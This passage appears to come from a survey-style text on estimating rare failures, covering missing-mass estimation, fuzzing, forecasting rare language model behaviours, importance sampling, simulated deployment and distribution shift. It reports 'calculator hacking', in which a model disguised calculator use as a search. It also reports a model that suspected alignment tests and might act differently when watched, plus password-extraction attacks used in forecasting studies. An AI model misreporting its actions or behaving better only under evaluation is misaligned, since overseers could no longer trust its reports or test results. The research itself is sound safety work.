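Good–Turing does achieve a small relative error when the expected number of kinds that appear once grows without limit as the sample grows. This happens under power laws, where the probability of the j-th most common kind falls roughly as j^(−1/a) for some a between 0 and 1. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) shows that the relative error then shrinks as n^(−a/2), where n is the sample size, and that no estimator can beat this rate for every power law. If a is one half, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The paper also gives a simpler proof of the impossibility theorem.

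So a heavy tail makes the missing mass easier to estimate, although heavy-tailed losses make the average loss much harder to estimate. These are tails of different things. For the missing mass, we rank the kinds from the most common to the rarest, and a heavy tail means that the rare kinds together have a lot of probability. Many of them will then turn up exactly once, and each one that does is a separate piece of evidence about the kinds still missing. Each adds exactly 1/n to the estimate, whether it was a harmless puddle or a fatal collision, so no single case can dominate. A single case often dominates an average of heavy-tailed losses. A delivery robot could easily face both tails, with thousands of odd situations of which a handful are disastrous. Its operators would then have a good estimate of how often something new will happen, but a poor estimate of how large the loss will be.

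Mossel and Ohannessian connect their theorem to Taleb's writing on black swans and conclude that "heavy tails are both necessary and sufficient" for estimating the probabilities of rare events. This is a little too strong, because they also show that the geometric family is learnable and cite results for some tails lighter than any power law.

### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers have put these ideas to practical use. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program many random inputs to try to make it crash. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrows from ecology to assess how safe a program is when a week of fuzzing finds no crash. Each input is like a captured animal, and the path it takes through the code is its species. An undiscovered crash would be an undiscovered species, so the probability that the next input reveals any new species is an upper bound on the probability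 that it reveals a new crash.

Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that only one input had taken | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
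| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

AFL displays the last row by default, and it would have misled the tester both times. In one case, the tester would have concluded that discoveries had stopped when they were still frequent. In the other, the tester would have expected frequent discoveries after they had nearly stopped.

Estimating how many species remain unseen is harder than estimating their total probability. A standard formula from ecology put the total number of paths at about 6,370 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, none of which led to a crash. The first estimate was much too high and the second too low.

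Böhme argues that testing can therefore show, with a certain likelihood, that bugs are absent, contrary to Edsger Dijkstra's remark that it can only show their presence. This is right for inputs that the fuzzer generates, and Böhme says in a footnote that all the statistical claims are limited to those. The argument offers little reassurance about an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

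AFL's inputs are also not i.i.d., because it keeps any input that reaches new code and makes variations on it. The chance of hitting a particular bug therefore rises as the search gets closer to it. In 2018 Böhme reported that the estimates still worked reasonably well. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found, however, that for fuzzers that adapt in this way, estimators designed for i.i.d. inputs systematically and substantially underestimate the risk. A tester who relies on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. The estimators would presumably also underestimate the risk when people probe a language model and follow up whatever looks promising.

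Corrections for unseen risks exist, but they are rough. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested three of them on eight programs. One gave estimates at least 100 times too low on every program. The best, their own, gave estimates about 30 times too high on average, which is the safer direction.

Lee and Böhme's main concern is a different error, which occurs when one input can belong to many species at once. In their made-up example, testers count blocks of code instead of whole paths, and after 99 runs, four blocks have each been reached by only one run. The hundredth run enters a rarely visited part of the program and reaches about a thousand new blocks. The Good–Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached at least one block no other run reached. There are three, so the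 estimate becomes 0.03. On the eight real programs, with a fuzzer that doesn't adapt, this cut the median error to about a fifth.

### Blind-spot mass

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) apply the method to machine learning. They argue that a model is unreliable in situations that are rare in its training data as well as those absent from it. They therefore define blind-spot mass, B(τ), as the total probability of all states with fewer than τ examples, which is the missing mass when τ is 1.

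Their main result is that about 95% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five examples. They get this figure both for 1,674 short recordings from wearable motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. They take the agreement between two such different fields as a sign that this is a general property of machine learning in use.

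B(5) depends almost entirely on how finely one divides the states. The wearable recordings cover 12 activities, such as walking and climbing stairs. If each activity is one state, B(5) is below 2%, which follows from the window counts that Pal and colleagues list for just five of the activities. They reached 95% by dividing the same recordings much more finely, by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. Since a state below the threshold has at most four recordings, this requires nearly 400 states. If the division were so fine that every recording had its own state, B(5) would be 100%.

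Pal and colleagues acknowledge the direction of this effect. In a second set of wearable data, with 1,533 recordings of two people, they increase the number of states from 14 to 44 and then 78, and report that the blind-spot mass rises each time. But even with 78 states, the mass could not exceed about 20% at a threshold of five. The agreement at 95% therefore reflects the chosen divisions more than it reflects wearables and hospitals.

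Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good–Turing method, but they compute their results with plug-in probabilities, where a state's probability is its share of the sample. A state that isn't in the sample therefore gets a probability of zero. At a threshold of one, this would make the blind-spot mass zero for any data, and the measure would be useless. The error is much smaller at a threshold of five. By the leave-one-out argument, the right estimate is the share of the sample in states with one to five examples, while the plug-in figure covers only states with one to four. The plug-in figure can therefore only be too low, and when it is already 95%, it is too low by at most five percentage points.

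A more serious problem is that a state with few examples may not be a blind spot. A model that has learned to recognise walking with the sensor tilted at 30 and 40 degrees may work well at 35. Pal and colleagues split a model's accuracy into two parts, one for well-supported states and one for the rest, and derive a ceiling on overall accuracy. The split is true by definition, but it lowers the ceiling only if the model does badly in the poorly supported states, which someone would have to measure.

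A better approach may be to replace fixed categories with a measure of similarity and estimate how likely the next case is to resemble nothing in the sample. The leave-one-out estimate is the share of cases in the sample that resemble no other case. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* that its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for any distribution, where n is the sample size. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, proves a related result for cases that resemble something seen a given number of times, and finds that overlaps between neighbourhoods barely affect the accuracy. Analysts still have to decide what counts as similar before they look at the data.

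### Unseen does not mean harmful

The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability of seeing something new, whether or not it causes a loss. Lee and Böhme tested fuzzers on four programs with real bugs. The estimated probability of reaching new code was on average about 125 to 3,600 times the probability of triggering an undiscovered bug, because nearly everything the fuzzers had yet to find was harmless. Their improved estimate was still about 40 to 350 times too high.

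The same method can estimate the probability of a new situation within a dangerous class. If 9 of the robot's 60 one-off situations involved a child, the estimated probability that the next situation is both new and involves a child is 0.9%. Feldman and colleagues prove that this estimate is as accurate as the ordinary one if the operators chose the class before studying the log. If they chose it afterward, the estimate can be badly wrong, unless the set of classes they were choosing from was limited enough.

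Another option is to weight each missing item by its severity. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) does this for a list of requirements that a system might violate, and adds up the weights of the violations that testing has not yet exposed. Pal and colleagues do something similar with made-up weights, such as 0.2 for walking and 1 for a fall. Both methods need the items and their weights in advance, so neither can account for a kind of event that nobody has thought of.

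The leave-one-out argument does extend to losses without any list. The estimate is the sum of the losses from situations whose kinds appear once, divided by n. If every situation of a given kind has the same loss, this equals, on average, the expected loss from kinds still missing after n − 1 situations. But it is again an average of losses, so a few enormous ones can make it unreliable. If each of the robot's 60 one-off situations had a loss of 0.01, the estimated loss from unseen kinds would be 0.0006 per situation. If one in 10,000 unseen situations would cause a loss of one million, the right figure is about 6, or 10,000 times higher. Even if such disasters were just as common among the one-off situations, there would be only a 0.6% chance of finding one among the 60. The 6% estimate of the missing mass would be equally good with or without such disasters.

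## Can rare failures be forecast before they occur?

A failure count of zero provides little information, and the missing mass includes harmless novelties as well as disasters. Researchers have tried two other approaches. One is to measure how close a system comes to failing and extrapolate from the closest calls. The other is to provoke failures and then correct for having made them more common. Both can estimate much smaller probabilities than ordinary testing can, but extrapolation requires a good measure of closeness to failure, and provocation requires a way to find the failures that matter.

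### The mathematics of the largest value

Like the shadow mean, extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The theory's central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the largest of n i.i.d. observations, after subtracting one constant and dividing by another, both of which may depend on n. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum converges as n grows, and the limit is not concentrated at a single point, then the limit belongs to one of three types.

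| Limit type | Chance that the rescaled maximum is below x | Typical tails | Effect of ten times as many observations on the typical maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)) | Thinner than any power law, such as normal or exponential | Adds about 2.3, for an exponential distribution with mean 1 |
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−a)) for x above 0 | Power laws with tail index a | Multiplies it by about 4.6, for a Pareto distribution with index 1.5 |
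| Reversed Weibull | exp(−(−x)^a) for x below 0 | Tails that end at a fixed maximum | Cuts the gap below the maximum to a tenth, for a uniform distribution |

The theorem is useful because it lets us describe the whole far tail with a few numbers, which we can fit to the largest values in a sample. However, it doesn't specify how large a sample must be for the limit to be accurate, and a modest sample may not be enough to identify which type applies.

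### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model chooses its words at random, using probabilities that it calculates, so a query it has refused a thousand times may still produce a harmful reply on the next attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than the replies alone, because two queries that have produced only refusals can have very different values of p, and p shows which of them came closer to producing the behaviour.

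The forecast starts by converting each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The researchers then take the ten highest scores from the test and estimate what share of all queries would score at least as high. For the highest of 1,000 scores, this share is about one in 1,000. Writing S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ, they fit a straight line to the ten points,

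ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

and extend it. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they read off the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n.

Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and a straight-line forecast assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast p is then about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. As the number of queries grows, the forecast always approaches certain failure, so it would eventually be too high for a system with a safeguard that keeps p below a fixed ceiling.

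The Gumbel type implies that the far tail follows a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect that type here by analogy with how a language model's average loss falls during training. The analogy is loose, so the case for the line depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

They tested it on four Claude models, using up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous substances. From evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

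The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Errors that large make a forecast useless, and a developer can't tell from a single forecast whether it has one. Larger evaluation sets reduced the error. In forecasts for 10,000 queries, the average error fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

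Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm, because a computer can calculate it without generating any replies. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each query and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Part of the improvement probably comes from the larger probabilities, since a forecast of 0.3 when the truth is 0.5 is wrong by only 0.2 orders of magnitude.

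The combined risk across all queries matters as well as the risk from the worst one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

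They suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. This seems too optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, compared with about two for going from 1,000 to 90,000. In one of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew with the length of the extrapolation.

### Why the line can miss

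Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the errors come from. Apart from a remainder that is small for some tails, the forecast minus the highest score in deployment is

T + C − G.

T is noise from the particular queries in the sample. It averages above zero when the line uses ten points, because the highest scores in a sample are usually rarer, on a logarithmic scale, than the method assumes. The line then predicts scores that are too high. This may be one reason only a third of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low.

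C comes from curvature. If the tail of the scores is thinner than exponential, the true curve bends below the line and the forecast is too high. If the tail is heavier, the forecast is too low.

G is the error from a rare, dangerous kind of input that is missing from the sample. It can only make the forecast too low, and it can be very large, because the scores of ordinary inputs may contain no information about the missing kind. A better method of fitting the line would not help. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are attacks optimised to extract it. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

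They also tried the forecast on real prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They based the score on the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

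This is much worse than the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported. The difference may arise because, in the earlier experiment, one model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same instructions, which left less room for a rare kind of query that a sample would miss. Real users write more varied prompts, and those are the ones a developer needs to forecast.

### Training a model to be predictable

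Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method, since the shape of the tail is a property of the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small sample and a simulated deployment. They use the sample to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower individual scores.

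With this restriction, training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank by a factor of nearly 8. Training the same model only to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6, although both kinds of training reduced the highest leak probability by about the same amount. In a second setting, where an agent crossed a grid with rare traps, the new method did no better than ordinary training (a factor of 14 compared with 15). When the researchers also applied a statistical correction to both forecasts, the factors rose to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

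Results on the toxic prompts were more modest. The first attempts ruined the models' replies. A version that changed the models very little cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Training against a score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score covers only the first word or word-fragment of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before training and the same number after. The model leaked the password in 388 replies before training and in none after, which by the rule of three puts the trained model's leak rate below about 0.04% for such prompts.

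The remedy works only if the simulated deployments contain the dangerous kind of input, because otherwise training can't bring that input's scores into line with the others. The method therefore suits failures that are rare but already known, and that a developer needs to forecast repeatedly from small samples.

### Provoking failures and reweighting them

Importance sampling takes the opposite approach and makes the rare event common. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in use, and q(x) its probability in a specially designed test. The probability of failure in use is then

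P(failure) = E_q[ (p(x)/q(x)) × 1(x fails) ],

where E_q is the average over the special test and 1(x fails) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the test makes a situation 5,000 times as common as it really is, each failure in it counts as one five-thousandth of a failure.

Testing this way can require far fewer decisions. In the catastrophe example, suppose that catastrophes happen only on icy bends, which account for one decision in 10,000, and that 1% of decisions there end in catastrophe. The overall probability is one in a million, as before. If half of a 100,000-decision test takes place on icy bends, the builders can expect about 500 catastrophes, each with a weight of 0.0002. Their estimate is then 500 × 0.0002/100,000, or one in a million, and it will be within 10% of the truth more than 95% of the time. Ordinary testing needed about 384 million decisions for the same accuracy.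 The test has to be run in a simulator because it involves so many catastrophes.

The formula requires q(x) to be above zero wherever a failure could occur in use. If the special test can never produce a particular dangerous situation, the estimate omits that situation's entire contribution, however long the test runs.

Barely meeting this condition is not much better than failing to meet it. Suppose that catastrophes on dry roads add another one in a million to the true probability, and that ordinary dry driving makes up the other half of the test. Those 50,000 decisions have only about a 5% chance of including a dry-road catastrophe. In the other 95% of tests, the estimate reflects only the danger that the designers had in mind, so the builders report about half of the true probability, with an error bar of less than 10% in each direction. The estimate is still unbiased, because a single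 dry-road catastrophe would raise it about twentyfold, but most builders would never see one.

### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran a controlled test of such methods on very small language models. They fed the models random strings of text and asked how often a given word-fragment would be the model's top choice for what comes next. They selected targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings. A one-in-a-billion output would appear only about four times in that many runs, so the "true" values for the rarest outputs are rough.

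Their importance sampling used the model's internal gradients to find inputs that favoured the target. They compared it with a method that needs no triggering input. This second method splits the model's internal activity into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and recombines parts from different inputs, so n real runs give n² artificial ones. Importance sampling did better overall, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

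Wu and Hilton nevertheless remain interested in the recombination method, because importance sampling is likely to return zero whenever the search for a triggering input fails. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets in the same test. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. They added a third method, multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. For example, an event with a probability of one in 10,000 can be split into four stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the stage before. Multilevel splitting gave less biased but more scattered estimates. It usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The recombination method did best when underestimates counted much more,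 so a regulator worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study a more realistic event, a harmful reply to one fixed query. They tested five models with safety training on 313 harmful requests. When one model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave its most likely reply to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

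Researchers can reduce the sampling needed by making an unsafe copy of the model, shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with compliance. They sample replies from the copy and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one such event.

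The comparison is weak for failures as rare as one in 10,000 replies, because the reference set of 10,000 ordinary replies would contain only one on average, and often none. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller estimates, including one of five in a trillion, but checking that estimate directly would take about 200 billion replies for each expected failure.

The results also show that one query can reveal little about others like it, since rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A sample of 30% of the queries was still enough to predict the worst case among the unseen ones. But the queries were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random, so the sample included other rewordings of nearly every unseen query. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the prediction would work for a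 new kind of request.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues use multilevel splitting to estimate how often models they can reach only by sending prompts give replies that run on far too long or repeat themselves endlessly. They start with 1,000 prompts, keep the 10% that produced the most extreme replies, create variations of those prompts, and repeat. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the successive cut-offs were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens (word-fragments), and 23% of the final batch reached the target of 6,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 2 in 10,000. It took 3,700 prompts, and an ordinary test of that size would have found fewer than one such reply on average.

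That probability applies to artificial prompts, which Eshra and colleagues generate from random numbers and the vocabulary of a second language model. Replacing the second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The researchers therefore say that their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

| Study | What varies | Event | Smallest probability reached |
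|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Random strings of text | The model outputs a chosen word-fragment | 1 in a billion, in very small models |
| Angell and colleagues | Replies to one fixed query | Another model judges the reply harmful | About 1 in 10,000, with smaller estimates unchecked |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | The reply is extremely long or repetitive | About 2 in 10,000 |

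None of these probabilities is the true risk of a deployed model. Calculating that risk would require a loss for each failure and the real distribution of users' prompts, which nobody can write as a formula.

### Replaying real conversations

In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues avoid unrealistic prompts by reusing real conversations. They take conversations with an existing model, remove its last reply and have the new model write another. They then count the misbehaviour in the new replies and use the result as a forecast of its behaviour after release. Realistic conversations also help because models can often recognise an artificial test. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, between August 2025 and March 2026.

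For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses in advance, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

- The simulation would forecast better than simply assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. This failed, with a p-value of 0.66.
- It would forecast better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty. The p-value was 0.047, but the researchers had corrected errors in the data after seeing the results, so they do not count this as confirmation.
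- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. Their audit of real conversations found none.

The researchers made the forecasts behind the first two results after the model's release, but before looking at the outcomes. Their original forecasts, made before release, were not significantly better than either alternative.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its simulation's forecasts across all the versions studied. The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. Its forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rates in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging, but a company does not know before release which rates will change.

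The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been a better forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Such differences are easier to fix than errors caused by changes in what users ask. Even so, an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it.

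The detection threshold of 0.003%, or about one reply in 35,000, comes from a calculation like those for clean records. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 20 cases. The researchers assume that their audit notices any behaviour that appears at least ten times, and a behaviour at the threshold would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But the audit is automated, and they could check it on only one new behaviour, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

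OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling, which is importance sampling again.

### The curse of rarity on the road

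*Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the same difficulty in driving. A traffic scene has a huge number of variables, including the position and speed of every vehicle, and only a tiny share of their possible combinations leads to a crash. Ordinary driving data therefore contain very little information about crashes. This hampers testing, as RAND's 275-million-mile figure illustrates, and it hampers learning because no crash was imminent in almost all the examples a program learns from.

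A year earlier, *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) had presented a way to speed up the testing. The researchers trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre when it was likely to matter. To make the training efficient, they deleted the uneventful moments from the data and joined up the critical ones. They then ran a real self-driving car on test tracks, surrounded by these simulated drivers.

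Importance weights convert the resulting crashes into an estimate of the crash rate in normal traffic. If human drivers cut in dangerously at one in 10,000 opportunities and simulated drivers at one in ten, a simulated crash after one such manoeuvre counts as a thousandth of a crash. The team reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same factors applied to deaths, RAND's distance would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

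The weights are accurate only if the data on human drivers are. If people cut in ten times as often as they do in the data, the estimated number of such crashes will be ten times too low. The test also covers only dangers that the simulated drivers can create. It would probably not have revealed the routing error that left a Waymo standing just past a freeway entrance ramp, because that danger began with the car's own route.

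Waymo can now measure its rate of injury crashes by counting them. Accelerated tests are still attractive for estimating the rate of deaths and for evaluating new versions of the software, since a company can't drive another 275 million miles before every update.

### Precursors and specified tests

Extrapolation can forecast a failure that has a measurable precursor, such as a rising elicitation probability or a series of near collisions, if the worst cases are of the same kind as the near misses. Importance sampling and splitting can forecast a failure that someone has specified precisely enough for a computer to recognise, if the search can find it. A failure may meet the conditions for only one of these approaches.

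The Year 2000 problem is an example of a failure that could be found before it occurred. Many programs stored years as two digits and risked treating 2000 as 1900. A program that handled only current dates could work perfectly throughout the 1990s, with no near misses to extrapolate from. Yet programmers could find the fault in an afternoon by setting a computer's clock forward, because they already knew which date to try.

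## What if deployment differs from the data?

Importance sampling works when the designers of a test know exactly how its conditions differ from those in deployment. Often the difference is accidental and nobody corrects for it. Statisticians call any difference between the two a distribution shift. Without a correction, more data of the same kind bring the empirical risk closer to the risk under the distribution that produced the data, which may differ from the risk in deployment.

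The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a drone-racing program that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After small changes to the track, human champions beat the program easily. A million more laps of the original track would have measured the program's speed there very precisely without revealing this weakness.

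### Inside and outside the support

Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in use, q(x) its probability in the data, and L(x) the average loss when the system meets it. The true risk is the sum of two parts:

R = (sum of p(x)L(x) where q(x) > 0) + (sum of p(x)L(x) where q(x) = 0).

The support of the data is the set of situations with q(x) above zero, meaning every situation the data collection could have produced, whether or not it did. A rare situation inside the support may be missing from the sample. Collecting more data will eventually produce it, but will never produce a situation outside the support.

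The builders can estimate the part inside the support with the weights from importance sampling, p(x)/q(x), on three conditions:

- They know these weights, or can estimate them from a log of the situations that the system meets in use. The log doesn't have to record any losses.
- A given situation causes the same average loss in the test and in use. This fails if x leaves out something important. For example, x might record rain but not worn tyres, and vehicles in use may have older tyres.
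- No important situation is so scarce in the data that the estimate depends on a handful of cases with huge weights.

The data provide no estimate of the part of the risk that comes from situations outside the support. If every loss lies between 0 and B, and these situations have total probability u in deployment, that part lies between 0 and u × B.

Suppose the builders of a delivery robot test it in a mild autumn and then release it for a whole year.

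| Weather | Share of test | Share of use | Average loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Rain | 10% | 39% | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| Snow | 0% | 1% | Unknown, at most 1,000 | None |

The unweighted test average approaches 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.014. The weighted average approaches 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.05 = 0.0255, which is the correct contribution of dry and rainy weather. Snow adds between 0 and 10. The true risk is therefore between 0.0255 and 10.0255, and a hundred million more autumn deliveries would not narrow that range.

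The builders could narrow it by assuming that snow is at most ten times as bad as rain, which lowers the upper limit to 0.0305. But autumn deliveries can't test that assumption. They could also collect data in snow, or keep the robot indoors when it snows, which reduces u to zero.

The builders in this example know that snow exists and how often it falls. If they didn't, they could not learn about the risk from the Good–Turing estimate, which only estimates the probability of new kinds of situation under the distribution that produced the log. After a long enough autumn test, the estimate would be close to zero, even though one delivery in a hundred over the year would take place in snow.

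### How the mismatch arises

Changes in the world can produce new situations, such as the altered racetrack, or change the right response to an old one. An email about a delayed parcel was probably genuine before parcel scams became common, but the same words later deserved more suspicion. Weights can't correct for this second kind of change because the loss from letting the message through has changed, even though the message is inside the support.

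Releasing the system can also change how people behave. Suppose a filter blocks every message that contains the word "prize". In the test, 80% of spam contains the word, so the filter misses 20%. After the release, spammers learn to misspell the word until only 10% of spam contains it, and the filter misses 90%. No sample of earlier mail, however large, could have measured the new miss rate, because spammers had no filter to get around when they wrote it.

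Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this effect in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their setup, the distribution of cases depends on the model in use, and the builders keep retraining on the latest data. For well-behaved loss functions, retraining converges to a stable model if people react mildly enough to each change, but that model may not be the one with the lowest risk.

A language model can behave differently in deployment than in testing if it recognises when it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

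That figure doesn't show that the model behaved any better as a result. The test might still be fair if the model were equally suspicious of real users. It misleads when the model's level of suspicion differs between the test and real use, and suspicion changes how it behaves. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases but only 5% of real ones, and that it misbehaves once in 1,000 cases when it isn't suspicious and never when it is. It would then misbehave in 4 of every 100,000 test cases and 95 of every 100,000 real ones, about 24 times as often. A larger test would only give a more precise estimate of the lower rate.

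In principle, the developers could correct this by giving the unsuspecting 4% of test cases a weight of about 24. They would have to identify those cases, perhaps from the model's written reasoning about its next step. This may become harder, since the AI Security Institute finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If a model suspected every test, there would be no unsuspecting cases to weight, and unsuspecting use would lie entirely outside the support of the test data. OpenAI replays real conversations to try to remove the clues that reveal a test.

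### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

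The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when its sensors detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first labelled her a vehicle, switched several times between that and an unknown object, then labelled her a bicycle, an unknown object and a bicycle again, but never a pedestrian. With each new label it discarded the record of her movements, so it mostly predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

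The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. After that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and it was designed not to use the maximum permitted braking just to make a collision less severe. It hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The car could have stopped in time within those limits if it had started braking two and a half seconds before the impact, when it had already been tracking her for about three seconds.

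This kind of situation was not rare in any useful sense. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and Arizona had laws against it. Pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night is less common, but every accident is unprecedented if we describe it in enough detail.

It is less clear whether Uber's data lacked such pedestrians, but that would not be the main explanation. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This slightly overstates the software's limits, because the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. But it assigned no destination to pedestrians outside crosswalks, whereas it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

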